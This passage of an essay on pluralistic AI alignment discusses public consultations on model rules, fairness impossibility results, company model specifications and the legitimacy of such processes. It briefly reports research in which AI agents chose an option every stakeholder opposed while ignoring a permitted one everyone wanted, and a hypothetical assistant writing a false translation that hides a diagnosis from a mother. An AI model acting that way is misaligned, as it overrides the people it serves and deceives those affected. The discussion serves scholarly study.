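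Libert and colleagues also found that AI agents can fail even when all the stakeholders agree. They tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs, including monitoring a chemical plant for leaks. Some models chose an option that every stakeholder opposed and ignored one that everyone wanted and had permitted. When the stakeholders disagreed, rewording the scenario without changing anything morally relevant could change how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. A company that settled on a fair rule would therefore still have to make its model apply the rule consistently.

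Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, give a reason not to be discouraged by impossibility proofs. Three common statistical definitions of fairness cannot all be met exactly, except in unusual circumstances. But when researchers tested 18 real datasets and allowed small departures from each definition, they found many models that came close to meeting all three. This is only an analogy for voting, since Arrow's and Sen's conditions are not statistical measures, but it shows that developers may be able to get close to perfect fairness even when achieving it is provably impossible. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, are less optimistic about universal moral alignment and want developers to replace it with explicit procedures that keep disagreement visible.

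### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about as well in maths and language.

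Participants agreed on many of the proposed rules that Anthropic collected, but most of these were general enough to resemble values, such as a principle in favour of balanced and objective information. The voting software divided participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers left out statements that the groups disagreed about. These included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore left open whether the individual or the common good should come first.

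The Community Alignment dataset consists of people's verdicts on particular cases. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences among answers varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. As a result, ordinary ratings can miss people's views. If a model offers two answers that both tell a young woman to follow her dreams, a rater who thinks she should listen to her parents can't record that view, and a better voting method can't recover it. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted models to produce deliberately different answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. Developers can use these to learn how preferences differ, but the dataset doesn't contain a rule for what to do when preferences conflict.

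OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

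These were verdicts too, and OpenAI had to infer rules from them. In one approach, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement and proposed changes to the Model Spec. In another, a researcher read people's reasons and proposed changes based on them, noticing, for example, that people would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI admits that inferring a general rule from such comments is inexact and that it did not ask participants whether they supported the resulting rules. People can agree on a case for different reasons, as Jonsen and Toulmin reported of the American commission on research, so a shared verdict is weak evidence of a shared rule.

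The figure of 80% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the model that ranked the answers had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with participants. An average can hide disagreement between countries. OpenAI focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, although it recognises that no single default will satisfy everyone.

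### What company documents say about contested questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains rules that users cannot change and defaults that they can. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the defaults include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any part of the spectrum of opinion. An assistant that follows them would normally explain several positions on abortion, but it could write a one-sided speech if a user asked for one. This approach combines Overton and steerable pluralism, within limits that OpenAI sets.

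Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be reticent about its own opinion on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because they have different values, but to state facts plainly when the evidence is clear. Where ethical traditions conflict, it wants Claude to emphasise the parts that concern cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. A follower of Gaus could approve of this, while Enoch might object that some disputes have a right answer other than compromise.

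Both companies publish rules as well as values, but their rules on contested questions mainly cover what a model should say. Dai and Xiao report research that tested ways of approximating political neutrality on nine models and 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer was perfectly safe but not very useful. Presenting several reasonable views was fair but could overwhelm people with information. Neither approach helps much when someone wants the assistant to act. A rule against lying to users, which the Model Spec also contains, does not clearly forbid the false translation, because the son knows it is false and his mother is not the user when he asks for it.

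### Whether consultation gives a company authority

Kasirzadeh, who separated the choice of values from the question of who may choose them, also helped develop COMAL (criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy), a framework for assessing such projects. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, which presents the framework, argues that supposedly pluralistic or collective projects can remain "democratically suspect" even when they consult people outside the company.

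OpenAI's consultation illustrates the problem under each heading. OpenAI chose which subjects counted as sensitive (criteria) and recruited only people who could read English (origin). It had them rank prepared answers (measurement) and concentrated on views they shared (aggregation). Its own staff then decided which changes to adopt (legitimacy). Participants could influence the result but could not reject the final rules or remove the people who wrote them. Ghosh and colleagues similarly criticise companies' published values because a small group inside one organisation writes them for users everywhere.

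OpenAI acknowledges some of this, listing legitimacy among the limitations of its consultation, partly because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps. It also gives reasons for keeping the final decision. Participants judged individual answers, so they had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a huge scale, or whether a model could reliably guess a user's intentions. Some proposals were also impractical. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a public document gives outsiders something definite to criticise and help improve.

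These are good reasons for a company to consult people and publish its rules, since a secret policy would be harder to correct. But these reasons do not show that the people who live under the rules have authorised them. A landlord who surveys his tenants may learn how to write better house rules, but the tenants have not voted for those rules by answering the survey. Users who dislike one company's rules can go to another, but the mother in Los Angeles cannot, because her son chose the assistant.

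A fairer procedure would help but would not solve everything. LaCroix considers the proposal that a system counts as aligned if an inclusive and transparent process chose its objectives, even if people still disagree about them. He replies that agreeing on a procedure leaves other causes of misalignment in place. For example, a citizens' assembly could vote that patients must always be able to learn their own diagnoses, and an assistant could still write the son's false translation because it did not recognise the letter as a diagnosis.
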